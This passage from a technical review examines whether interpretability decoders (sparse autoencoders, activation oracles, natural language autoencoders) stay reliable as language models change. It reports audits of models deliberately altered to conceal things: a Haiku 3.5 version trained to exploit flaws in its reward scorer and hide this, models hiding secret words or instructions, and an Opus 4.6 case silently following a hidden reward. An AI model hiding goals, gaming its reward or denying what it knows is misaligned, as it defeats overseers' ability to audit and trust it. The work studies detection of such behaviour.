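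They tested three kinds of shift: web text from after the model's training data ended, financial filings, and prompts designed to make models invent facts. The table gives two measures for sparse autoencoders. The removal effect is how much the model's chosen output weakens when researchers remove the 32 features the dictionary ranks as most important. A higher value means the ranking picks out features the model relies on. The added loss is the change in prediction error when reconstructions replace the activations, and lower is better.

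| Model and text | Removal effect: unchanged | Retrained | Adapted | Added loss: unchanged | Retrained | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, newer web text | 0.796 | 0.856 | 0.871 | 0.0185 | 0.0375 | 0.0011 |
| GPT-2, financial filings | 0.667 | 0.797 | 0.809 | 0.0089 | 0.0065 | 0.0037 |
| GPT-2, misleading prompts | 1.134 | 1.276 | 1.303 | 0.0406 | 0.0300 | 0.0017 |
| Pythia-1.4B, newer web text | 1.536 | 1.681 | 1.677 | 0.0216 | 0.0563 | 0.0207 |
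| Pythia-1.4B, financial filings | 1.690 | 1.848 | 1.946 | 0.0170 | 0.0261 | 0.0098 |
| Pythia-1.4B, misleading prompts | 1.425 | 1.855 | 1.885 | 0.0252 | 0.0209 | 0.0163 |

The adapted dictionary beat the unchanged one in every comparison and the retrained one in all but one. The gain was much smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model tested, where the removal effect on the misleading prompts rose from 0.789 to 0.794 and the added loss fell from 0.065 to 0.060.

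The method leaves the encoder unchanged, so every input activates the same features at the same strengths. The old list of features therefore stays usable, but the method doesn't add features for concepts that lacked one. Better reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that the features' names are still accurate. Lim and colleagues note that a feature's meaning and effects can change when its direction changes, even if it activates on the same inputs.

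All of these tests changed the text but kept the same target model. Light fine-tuning might cause a similar rotation, and Duan's realignment of stale probes suggests that a small set of unlabelled prompts could correct it.

### Different dictionaries from the same model

Two dictionaries trained on the same model and data learn different features if they start from different random weights. Delisle and Tan cite a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose in which only 30% of features recurred between runs on Llama-3-8B. In Delisle and Tan's own experiments, a feature counted as shared if the other dictionary had a feature within about 46° of it. Even by this generous standard, the five worst-affected models shared only 47% to 63% of their features between runs.

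The features that seemed most important were the least reproducible. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. The dominant direction is largely responsible. For example, a dictionary can reconstruct the activation (10, 0) with one feature along (1, 0) at strength 10, or with two features along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each at strength 6.25, whose second coordinates cancel. Both reconstructions are perfect, so TopK does not favor the simpler one, and each run learns a different combination. Removing the first feature of the pair leaves −3.75 in the second coordinate. This worsens the model's predictions, which makes the removed feature look important.

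When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. But sharing across the whole dictionary remained at 44–68%, so the dominant direction explains why the most prominent features differ but not why so many of the others do.

A penalty on feature strengths also helps. In the example, the single feature has a total strength of 10 and the pair has 12.5, so the penalty favours the single feature. Adding a penalty in GPT-2 raised sharing among the top 50 features from 6.4% to 94.9%. In crosscoders, however, Minder and colleagues found that a similar penalty makes old concepts look new. BatchTopK corrects that error but can leave the most important features less reproducible. This conflict may be mild in Gemma 2 2B, which Minder and colleagues used for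 their main experiments, since 72.5% of the model's top 50 features recurred in ordinary BatchTopK dictionaries.

More training data improves the reproducibility of a dictionary's features but doesn't guarantee it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma-2-2B with BatchTopK, the share of features that strictly matched the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller sample sizes, so a good reconstruction score doesn't show that the features would stay the same with more data.

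Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two dictionaries will converge as data increases if certain conditions hold. One condition is that only one set of features, ignoring order, achieves the lowest possible loss. If several sets do equally well, as with the two ways of rebuilding (10, 0), the dictionaries can still differ however much data is used. Training must also find the best solution, which nobody can assume for a large network.

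The instability may be less serious for the information as a whole than for individual features. Gerasimov et al. (2026), cited by both Delisle and Tan and Ghosh et al., found that the spaces spanned by the features largely recur, and that the features that do recur carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Two runs may therefore describe the same activations with different lists of features.

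A claim that a concept has appeared or vanished depends on which features the dictionary lists. Suppose a developer trains one dictionary on a model before an update and another after it, each with 100,000 features. If only 30% of features recur between training runs on an unchanged model, about 70,000 features will seem to have vanished and as many will seem new, even if the update did nothing. If the developer finds 75,000 unmatched features, at most the extra 5,000 or so are evidence of a change, and the comparison doesn't show which ones they are. The developer would need to train several dictionaries on each version to find features that recur within one version and are missing from the other. If someone can label examples of a particular concept, a new probe trained on them could then check whether the information is really absent from the model.

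## Decoders that describe activations in words

A sparse dictionary can report only the concepts on its list, but a decoder that writes English might describe an unlisted concept by combining ordinary words. These decoders usually start as copies of the target model, so they benefit when the target becomes more capable, but a copy can't read activations without training. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues inserted an activation from deep in the network where the copy expected a word, the copy produced nonsense. How well these decoders keep pace therefore depends on what their training rewards.

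### Questions with known answers

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) trained a copy of the target model as the decoder, using questions whose answers they knew from the target's instructions. They gave the target an instruction followed by an ordinary request, such as "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?", and recorded its activations at layer 15. Another language model wrote a question about how the target would behave ("How will the assistant speak?") and the answer ("Like a pirate"). The decoder received the activations and then the question as input, and training made the correct answer more probable. The full set had 16,732 examples.

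A decoder could do well in this training by recovering the word "pirate" from the activations over the instruction. To prevent this, the researchers supplied only the activations over "What color is the sky?" in some examples. These still contain information about the pirate, because attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones.

In one test, hidden instructions told Llama 3 8B to pretend to be a particular scientist. The decoder had access only to the activations over the user's messages, while GPT-4 had access to the whole conversation, including the replies. The decoder still did better at identifying the scientist, by 18.7 percentage points. In one conversation, the replies could have come from either Alan Turing or Claude Shannon, who both worked on codes, and the decoder's answer pointed to Shannon.

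Activation oracles use the same method with many more examples, of several kinds. Karvonen and colleagues found that both the number and the variety of examples helped. When they kept the total at 400,000 examples but replaced many of the labelled questions with the task of predicting nearby words, most of the results improved.

The oracle adds each target activation *v* to its own activation *h* at a placeholder token, after rescaling *v* to the length of *h*:

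*h′* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v*/‖*v*‖.

This protects the oracle against drift in the length of activations. If an update doubled the length of every activation, the oracle's input would stay the same, but if the update rotated the activations, the input would change.

### A short list between target and decoder

Nobody can trace an oracle's answer to a particular part of the activation. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) makes a decoder's answers traceable by placing a sparse list of concepts between the target and the decoder. An encoder scores each activation against 32,768 learned directions and keeps only the 16 highest scores. The decoder, again a copy of the target with a small trained addition, receives only those scores.

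To train the encoder and decoder together, the researchers cut web text into passages of three 16-token pieces. The target reads the first two pieces, the encoder compresses its activations over the second, and the decoder learns to predict the third. This stage needs no labels because the correct answer is already in the text. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the target assumes about its user.

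People can use the list of active concepts to check the decoder's answers. When the target refused a harmful request, its stated reason was typically to protect the user, but the decoder's answer was legal liability. The researchers found that concepts labelled with liability were active. This is evidence that the target represented liability, but not that liability caused the refusal.

Labels on the list can also mislead. In a conversation where the target assumed that the user was male, the relevant concepts had labels such as "the name 'Luis'", and someone reading only the labels might not have guessed what the decoder used them for. Like a sparse dictionary, the list has a fixed length, so it could lack entries for concepts that a later model forms. Adding training data made the concepts easier to interpret, but the improvement began to level off after about 100 million tokens.

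### Rebuilding an activation from its description

In a natural language autoencoder, the copy that writes a description *z* of an activation *h* is the verbalizer, and the copy that rebuilds the activation from *z* is the reconstructor. If *R*(*z*) is the rebuilt activation, training minimises the average of

‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

over many activations and the descriptions that the verbalizer writes for them.

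For a warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut off pieces of text at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model would need to keep track of at each cut. They trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the target's activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions.

The researchers then trained the verbalizer with reinforcement learning, because a description is a series of discrete word choices and they could not pass gradients back through it. For the open models, the verbalizer wrote several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor rebuilt the activation from each one. Training made the descriptions with smaller reconstruction errors more likely, while a penalty kept the verbalizer close to its original writing style. The reconstructor learned from the same descriptions by ordinary regression.

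Researchers usually score these decoders, like sparse dictionaries, by the share of variance explained. The decoders typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. The score grew roughly with the logarithm of training time, so each doubling of training time raised it by about the same amount.

The two models could score well by hiding a private code in the descriptions. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information was in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

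Some evidence suggests that a stronger target model gives a better decoder. Among decoders for three Claude models, the decoder for Opus 4.6, the strongest model, did best on four of five tests of whether its descriptions contained known information, though it had the lowest reconstruction score. However, the three decoders had different training budgets, and a stronger model's activations may simply contain more of the information being tested for.

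These decoders also take much more processor time to train than oracles. Reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B took 576 processor-hours (a day and a half on 16 high-end processors), while the oracle for the 70-billion-parameter model took 90.

### Four audits with an unchanged oracle

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on original models and applied them, without further training, to fine-tuned copies. In three of their four audits, the copy was hiding something. In the fourth, the researchers had fine-tuned models on harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports, and an auditing agent had to work out what had changed.

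| Audit | What the oracle had to reveal | Activation oracle | Best earlier method that reads internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A secret word that the model hints at but never says | 21% | 4% |
| Secret side constraint | A coded instruction that the model follows silently | 59% | 52% |
| User gender | The gender that the model assumes but denies knowing | Better than the earlier method | — |
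| Harmful advice | The subject of the harmful training data | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 |

The secret words appeared nowhere in the prompts, so the unchanged oracle was reading information that fine-tuning had added. But it was wrong about 80% of the time. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, prompting the model in ordinary text worked better than the oracle on the secret side constraint, because people could get the model to reveal it.

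Karvonen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, such as a woman's favourite food, and asked the oracle for these facts when the prompt contained only a name. The oracles for open models answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for copies without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The scores may be low partly because the fine-tuned models' activations didn't represent the facts reliably. These models answered over 80% of open questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

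Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a harder audit on a version of Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. AI agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify the cause of this behavior without seeing the training data, while agents with a sparse autoencoder could not do so reliably. However, the researchers had initialized the verbalizer from the altered model, so the verbalizer's weights already contained knowledge of those flaws. The audit therefore supports building a new decoder from each new model rather than keeping an old one.

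### Oracles on ordinary reasoning

The oracles did much worse outside these audits. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026) describes tests on Qwen3 32B, an open model, mostly while it worked through puzzles and mathematics. The oracle's answers were vague 49.4% of the time. One typical answer was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which is true of almost any mathematics problem. Other answers were specific but wrong. During a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle reported that the model was considering how many eggs some hens had laid.

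The oracle also failed to predict the answers to arithmetic problems from the activations just before the model replied. It kept giving 10 or 12, even when the correct answer was 138 or −8,369. The researchers did not check whether the correct number was among the oracle's other likely answers.

A more careful test used puzzles in two versions, one with a necessary fact and one without it. The researchers inserted the same neutral words, such as "That means we only need to", into the model's reasoning on both versions and had the oracle read the activations over those words. In 53 of 54 cases the oracle gave the same answer about whether information was missing, and it identified the missing fact at most once. The oracle could have failed, or the activations over those words may not have contained the information. Training a new probe at the same positions would help distinguish these explanations.

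For sycophancy, a probe distinguished answers that the model had changed to please the user from those it hadn't with an AUC of 0.77, while the oracle reached 0.60 at best. The comparison favours the probe, because the researchers scored it on its own training examples. Still, it suggests that the activations contained information that the oracle did not report.

### Keeping the old decoder after fine-tuning

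Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested what happens to a verbalizer when its target model changes. They used three fine-tuned versions of each of the four open models that had trained autoencoders available, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each version hid one secret word, either "moon", "ship" or "snow". The unchanged verbalizers named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions.

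An auditor reads many positions, so a word that recurs would stand out even at these rates. Reading every position takes a lot of compute, since each description averages 130 tokens. But on three of the study's four datasets, descriptions of a well-chosen 5% of positions were almost as likely as descriptions of every position to reveal what the auditor was looking for.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured reconstruction instead. They applied the same four autoencoders to fine-tuned models and compared the results with how far fine-tuning had moved the activations. They scaled this shift so that 0 means no movement and 1 is about the typical spread between neutral prompts in the original model. They concluded that developers can reuse an autoencoder after light fine-tuning. Reconstruction became noticeably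 worse only for the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the descriptions mention what an update changed. Suppose a decoder explains 70% of the variance, leaving an error of 0.30, and an update shifts the activations by 0.05 on the same scale. If the decoder kept describing the old model and missed the shift completely, its error would rise to about 0.35 and its score would fall only from 0.70 to 0.65.

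To get around this, Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran the same prompt through the original and fine-tuned models and gave the verbalizer the difference between the two activations. Subtracting mostly cancels what the models share, and the verbalizer rescales its input to a fixed length, so even a small difference becomes as large as any other input. This revealed the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models, although the verbalizer had never been trained on differences.

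They had reason to expect subtraction to work. In analogies of the form "king" minus "man" plus "woman", descriptions of the combined activation named the fourth word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. But the method requires two models with matching coordinates, so it cannot compare a model with a separately trained successor.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report good transfer between versions of the same Claude model, but say they did not study it carefully. None of these experiments tests an old decoder on a target that has become much more capable.

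### Reading the text instead of the model

A decoder may simply recover the words near an activation and answer from those, which researchers call text inversion. Like the human simulator from the 2021 argument, such a decoder can stay accurate after every update yet reveal only what a careful reader could find in the text.

Activation oracles are especially prone to text inversion, because about 600,000 of their million training examples train them to produce nearby words. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes an experiment that changed an earlier step in a model's reasoning to give the model a different reason to go back and correct itself. The words at the position the oracle read stayed the same. The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of 15 cases, but each time it repeated a word from just before that position.

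Text inversion can't explain the secret-word results of Torrielli and colleagues. They gave identical text, containing none of the secret words, to three versions of the same base model. The verbalizer named a version's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions and another version's word at no more than 2.8%, a difference that must have come from the activations.

Natural language autoencoders sometimes quote the input. They can't copy all of it, because each description has fewer than 500 tokens and training included activations from longer texts. But copying the most useful parts could crowd out information about the model's reasoning.

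Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that the target model could not report from the text. For example, they asked Qwen3-8B to identify an essay writer's native language or the period in which a book was written. It was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text. The descriptions apparently made some of its latent knowledge usable.

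Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, which leaves less for a decoder to add. Bazzani and Mossing therefore recommend looking for new properties when an old test stops working on a stronger model. Even developers who refit the decoder for each new model could fall behind, because they may also have to replace the tests that show whether it works.

A decoder's answers can also come from its own inferences or training rather than from the activations. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has picked up several clues about a user but has not inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle might make that inference itself and attribute it to the target. In the tests on Qwen3, the oracle often answered questions about politically sensitive topics correctly without receiving any activations, because it was a copy of Qwen and had already learned the facts. Building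 the oracle from a copy of a more capable model could make both problems worse, since it can infer more from the same clues.

### False claims and the reconstruction reward

Confabulation means stating false details with apparent confidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. (In the three open models that Lek and colleagues trained, it rose.)

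Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstructed activations became. Deleting a true claim usually did more damage than deleting a false one, but false claims related to the topic helped more than unrelated false claims. If a text discusses Korean historical records, for example, naming a chronicle it never mentions may still improve the reconstruction.

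A decoder's descriptions are more often right about broad themes than about names and quotations, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. Auditors can use these patterns as rules of thumb, but the rules would help less if an update caused the decoder to repeat the same mistake everywhere.

Bazzani and Mossing changed the reward instead. For the last 50 rounds of training, a language model checked the decoder's claims against the text, rewarding true ones and penalising false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate. The main drawback was that the decoder became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected into the target. When they applied this reward throughout a long training run, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

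The checker could judge only claims that the text confirmed or contradicted, so it could penalise an invented quotation but not a false statement about why the model chose its answer. If claims about the text became more accurate, auditors might even trust the unchecked claims too much.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the reconstruction test itself. They imagine a state described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to rebuild the activation, in which case the second could be true, false or missing without affecting the score. If the second claim does affect the score, it is rewarded for moving the reconstruction closer to the activation, whether or not it is true.

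They see support for this in the deletion experiment, where false claims near the topic were more useful than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score measured closeness. The experiment deleted only claims about the input text, so it did not test claims about what the model was doing.

Tests that change the model's behaviour provide a partial answer. In one experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a formula in its instructions rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the verbalizer's description to say that even numbers were penalised, then used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations. They added the difference between these activations to the model's own activation at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers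 more often than after a random change to its activation.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words picked out a state that affects behaviour, but argue that the intervention, not the reconstruction score, showed this. They also question whether the state is a belief about rewards, since a representation of the task's instructions might respond in the same way.

Their objection is right about what the score can establish, but a description can still be useful before anyone has confirmed it. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The flawed data independently confirmed the idea. A model with a concealed goal may leave no comparable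 evidence, and Šekrst and Geld point out that auditors most need the decoder in such cases.

### Information at other layers

A standard natural language autoencoder reads a single layer, often about two thirds of the way through the network. In the audit of Haiku 3.5, a decoder just before the midpoint explicitly mentioned the flaws in the scoring system. A decoder at two thirds of the depth mentioned particular habits that exploited those flaws, but not the idea that connected them, so an auditor with only that decoder would have missed the cause of the habits.

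Bazzani and Mossing found the same problem with six secret words in Qwen3-8B. Their decoder, trained on layer 24, named these words more reliably when they gave it an activation from an earlier layer. They then trained a decoder that receives activations from 28 layers at once, layers 8 to 35. It recovered the six words more often and roughly matched or outperformed the original on other tests.

This decoder sees more layers, but its reward still depends only on rebuilding layer 24, so it may leave out information from other layers that doesn't help with that. Longer training can make this worse. All of the study's test scores rose during the first 100 of 500 training rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to reveal a book's period or a plausible method for solving a mathematics problem.

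Other scores may have stopped rising because the activations contain no more of the relevant information. After the first 100 rounds, the decoders got no better at telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and the researchers' changes to the method didn't help. Answering that question requires knowing what the model would have done without the hint, and its activations may contain little about this.

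### How researchers made the test models

Much of the evidence for these decoders comes from models that researchers deliberately altered, so it depends on how they altered them. Training a model on one narrow subject can leave a trace of that subject in its activations, whatever the prompt. A decoder could detect this trace without being able to follow the model's reasoning.

Karvonen and colleagues tried to avoid such traces by mixing in ordinary conversations, which made up 90% of the training data for the secret-word and gender models and 50% for the harmful-advice models. As a side effect, only one of the six harmful-advice models showed the broader misbehaviour that the scoring scheme was designed to detect. A score of 2 out of 5 meant the auditor had identified the subject of the training data, and for most of these models there may have been nothing more to find.

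*Current activation oracles are hard to use* shows in an experiment that a constant trace is easy to read. The researchers pushed a model's activations slightly towards the concept of a pirate. The model's text hardly changed, but the oracle described thoughts of adventure and the sea. Fine-tuning a model to keep a secret may push its activations in a similar way. Consistent with this, Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that the most informative positions for recovering a secret word were before the user's prompt.

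A model that becomes more capable through long and varied training may leave no such trace. Its new concepts might be active only on the few problems that need them, and at different layers. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their fine-tuning changed only a few aspects of behaviour, while realistic training changes many more. A more direct test would teach several copies of a model the same new skill in different ways, then check whether one unchanged decoder could describe that skill in every copy.

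## Whether the decoder must be as capable as the model

Many decoders that describe activations in words start as copies of the target model, so they begin with all of its knowledge. A linear probe has no prior knowledge but can still detect a harmful request, because people supply the labels. A decoder's capability matters more when it has to infer what an activation means without those labels. If that requires a decoder as capable as its target, the developer of the world's most capable model can build one only from that model.

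### Explaining GPT-2 with GPT-4

In an early attempt to automate interpretation, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, a much weaker model (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, 2023). A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its activation is one number for each token.

*Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes the procedure. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 50,000 pieces of text. They showed GPT-4 the 20 pieces that activated a neuron most strongly, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. A separate model, the simulator, used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token of a text. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

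Suppose a neuron's activations on the words "The old ferry docked" are 0, 0, 6 and 2. Given the explanation "boats and harbours", the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10 and 10, which has a correlation of 0.82 with the actual activations. Given the explanation "adjectives", it predicts 0, 10, 0 and 0, and the correlation is −0.47. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so it doesn't matter that the predicted numbers are too large.

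A high correlation doesn't show that the explanation captures what the neuron does for GPT-2. To test this, the researchers replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much GPT-2's output probabilities changed. They compared this with the change when they used the neuron's average activation instead:

score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with average activation).

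Changes of 0.02 and 0.10 would give a score of 0.8. This test takes a lot of computing, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on the correlation.

According to OpenAI's announcement of "Language models can explain neurons in language models", the method produced explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 of the explanations, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly.

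### How the scores changed with size

Bills and colleagues also varied the size of each model in turn. Atkinson and Feucht report that the scores rose slowly as the explainer grew, while a larger target made them "plummet". At face value, these two rates suggest that a decoder that grows with its target will fall behind. OpenAI also reports that even GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did.

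The second rate may not apply to decoders in general. OpenAI suggests that larger models may score worse because their later layers are harder to explain. Single neurons are also a poor unit of explanation, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. When Bills and colleagues searched one layer for directions that were easy to explain, the directions they found scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. They chose these directions for their high scores, so the result doesn't show how much of the layer such directions could cover. But it does show that a neuron's low score can come from the choice of unit rather than from a weak explainer.

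*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), a smaller study of nine image models, found no such fall. It reported little or no difference in how well people could interpret the models' units, whatever the size of the model or its training data. This also counts against the early hope, which Hubinger attributed to Olah, that better models would be easier to interpret.

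In an online discussion of the GPT-4 work, *New OpenAI Paper*, readers disagreed over whether a larger target needs a more capable explainer. One argued that an explainer needs some minimum ability, but that this minimum needn't rise with the size of the target. This is plausible if a larger model mainly has more parts of the same difficulty, because the explainer can go through them one at a time, but less so if the parts become harder to understand.

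### Explaining features instead of neurons

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues later applied the same idea to the features of sparse dictionaries in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They had Llama 3.1 70B explain features from two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. For each feature, Llama received 40 short passages, chosen to include weak activations as well as strong ones. They put the cost at $200 per million features. At that rate, new explanations for a dictionary of 16 million features would cost about $3,200, so the expense of naming features is unlikely to make a decoder fall behind.

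They also replaced the simulator with tests that need less compute. A feature is inactive on almost all text, so they treated an explanation as a classifier and checked whether another model could use it to tell which passages activate the feature. A larger explainer helped, but the benefit levelled off.

Paulo and colleagues also give a reason why capable targets may be hard to explain. To describe which inputs activate a feature, an explainer has to approximate the computation that leads up to it. Suppose a feature in a chess network is active whenever a certain bishop sacrifice wins. An explainer that can't work out why the sacrifice wins will find no pattern in the positions, but it could still detect that strengthening the feature makes the network choose the sacrifice. Paulo and colleagues therefore scored some explanations by a feature's effect on the output. Some features were easier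 to explain this way, such as one that made a model produce words about reputation. This kind of explanation requires a less capable explainer, but it leaves out why the target produces that output, which may be what an auditor most needs to know.

All of these trends depend on scores that later work has questioned. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether each neuron was active on all and only the texts that fit GPT-4's explanation of it, and whether changing the neuron had the effect the explanation implied. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that a feature's simulation score varies widely between draws of test passages. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) warns of patterns in the test data that let a scorer do well without using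 the explanation, and includes a control in which the explanation is blank.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* also limited explanations to ten words. Simulation scores fell for Apertus-8B but hardly changed for Pythia-160M, which is about fifty times smaller. Features of larger models may need longer descriptions, although these two models differ in more than size.

### A strong describer connected to weaker models

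A describer can also explain a feature from its direction, without example passages. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) added a feature's direction to a language model's activations at one layer and fine-tuned the layers above to write an explanation. They trained on explanations from Neuronpedia, a public collection of features that language models have labelled from example texts. They had a language model judge how often the describer's explanations of new features agreed with Neuronpedia's.

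They built describers from Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters. To let the largest one read the two smaller models, they ran the same unlabelled text through both models and fitted an adapter,

*A*(*x*) = *Wx* + *b*,

that turns an activation *x* from the small model into an approximation of the large model's activation for the same token. A feature direction *v* then becomes *Wv*. Duan repaired stale probes with a similar map, but between two versions of one model.

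The table gives the percentage of explanations that agreed with Neuronpedia's on three sets of features. The stricter sets contain only features with especially clear explanations.

| Target | Describer | Standard set | Stricter set | Stricter set, first-listed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Its own | 17.6 | 14.7 | 35.5 |
| 1 billion | 27 billion, with adapter | 18.2 | 17.4 | 39.0 |
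| 4 billion | Its own | 37.6 | 39.4 | 56.0 |
| 4 billion | 27 billion, with adapter | 32.8 | 32.1 | 49.0 |
| 27 billion | Its own | 52.3 | 56.1 | 80.5 |

The large describer did slightly better than the smallest model's own describer. This gain is uncertain, because Meng and colleagues trained each describer only once, and a version of the small describer trained on half as many examples scored 19.6 on the standard set. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the large describer's extra ability didn't make up for what the adapter lost, and it did 5 to 7 points worse than the model's own describer.

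Scores also rose when the describer and target grew together, although the GPT-2 study might suggest they would fall. But each model had a different dictionary, and the test sets left out any feature whose example texts had no clear common theme. A larger model could therefore have many more features that people can't name, and this wouldn't lower its score.

In all of these transfers, the decoder is stronger than the model it reads, but the worry about capability concerns a decoder that is weaker. Meng and colleagues didn't connect a small describer to a large target. Building an adapter would be harder in that direction. If the target's activations had 5,000 numbers and the describer's had 1,000, any linear map from the target to the describer would send at least 4,000 independent directions to zero. The closest experiment transferred an anchored probe from a small Llama model to a much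 larger one, but that probe was trained on labels and didn't have to produce descriptions.

### Whether a model explains itself best

The result for the 4-billion-parameter model suggests that familiarity with a target can matter more than ability. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. Their hypothesis, which they call privileged access, is that a model trained to explain its own internal computations will explain them more accurately than a different model trained on the same task.

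Several explainer models were trained on dictionary features from the target model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the matching Neuronpedia explanations. A learned linear map was used wherever an explainer's activations differed in length from the target's. The explainers were then tested on new features and, without further training, on whole activations. For features, the score is a language model's rating of how closely the explanation matches Neuronpedia's. For whole activations, it is the correlation between simulated and actual activations. Both scores are out of 100.

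| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (an earlier version) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map starting from random values | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map trained in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Copying the explanation of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The 70-billion-parameter model did worse than a copy of the target, although it is far more capable. On whole activations, it did worse than even a simple lookup. Li and colleagues trained it with LoRA, but this doesn't explain the gap, because the 8-billion-parameter model did just as well with LoRA as with full training.

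Much of the gap came from translating activations between the two models. When Li and colleagues first trained the map to match the two models' activations on ordinary text, the larger model's score on whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8. A better translation might raise it further. The earlier version of Llama did as well as the target, so an explainer doesn't have to be an exact copy. Li and colleagues conclude that an explainer's success depends on how similar its activations are to the target's.

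An explainer also needs fewer training examples when it is similar to the target model. With 0.8% of the training features, the copy of the target reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its final scores, which were lower. A developer who has to refit a decoder after every release therefore has a strong reason to start from a copy of the new model.

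Neuronpedia's explanations are not always right. Li and colleagues examined 100 of the explainer's answers that scored zero and attributed more than 40% of the zeros to poor reference labels. One label described a feature as marking technical terms, but the explainer correctly identified it as marking comparisons and contrasts, as in "rather than". An explainer can therefore sometimes be more accurate than the labels it learned from.

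To avoid relying on labels, Li and colleagues also asked explainers to predict the results of experiments. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" and recorded whether removing the hint changed its answer. A trained copy of Qwen predicted the exact outcome 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a trained Llama-3.1-8B. Before training, Qwen scored 8.9%. In an experiment that replaced some of Qwen's activations with those from a different sentence, the trained copy scored 64.0% and the trained Llama 54.1%.

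The hint experiment doesn't prove that the copy was reading the target's internal states, because the copy could instead have predicted its own answers with and without the hint. Those predictions would probably fit the target too, since the two have nearly the same knowledge and habits. But a developer could not rely on such predictions to find out why the target gave an answer.

These main experiments show that an explainer's greater ability can't make up for dissimilar activations. But every explainer was about as large as its target or larger, so the experiments don't show how much ability an explainer needs when its activations are similar to the target's.

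### Access and independence

A separately trained decoder may not translate the target model's activations well. If the target is the most capable model available, the decoder will also be less able than the target to interpret the information in those activations. A copy of the target avoids both problems, but it can share the target's mistakes.

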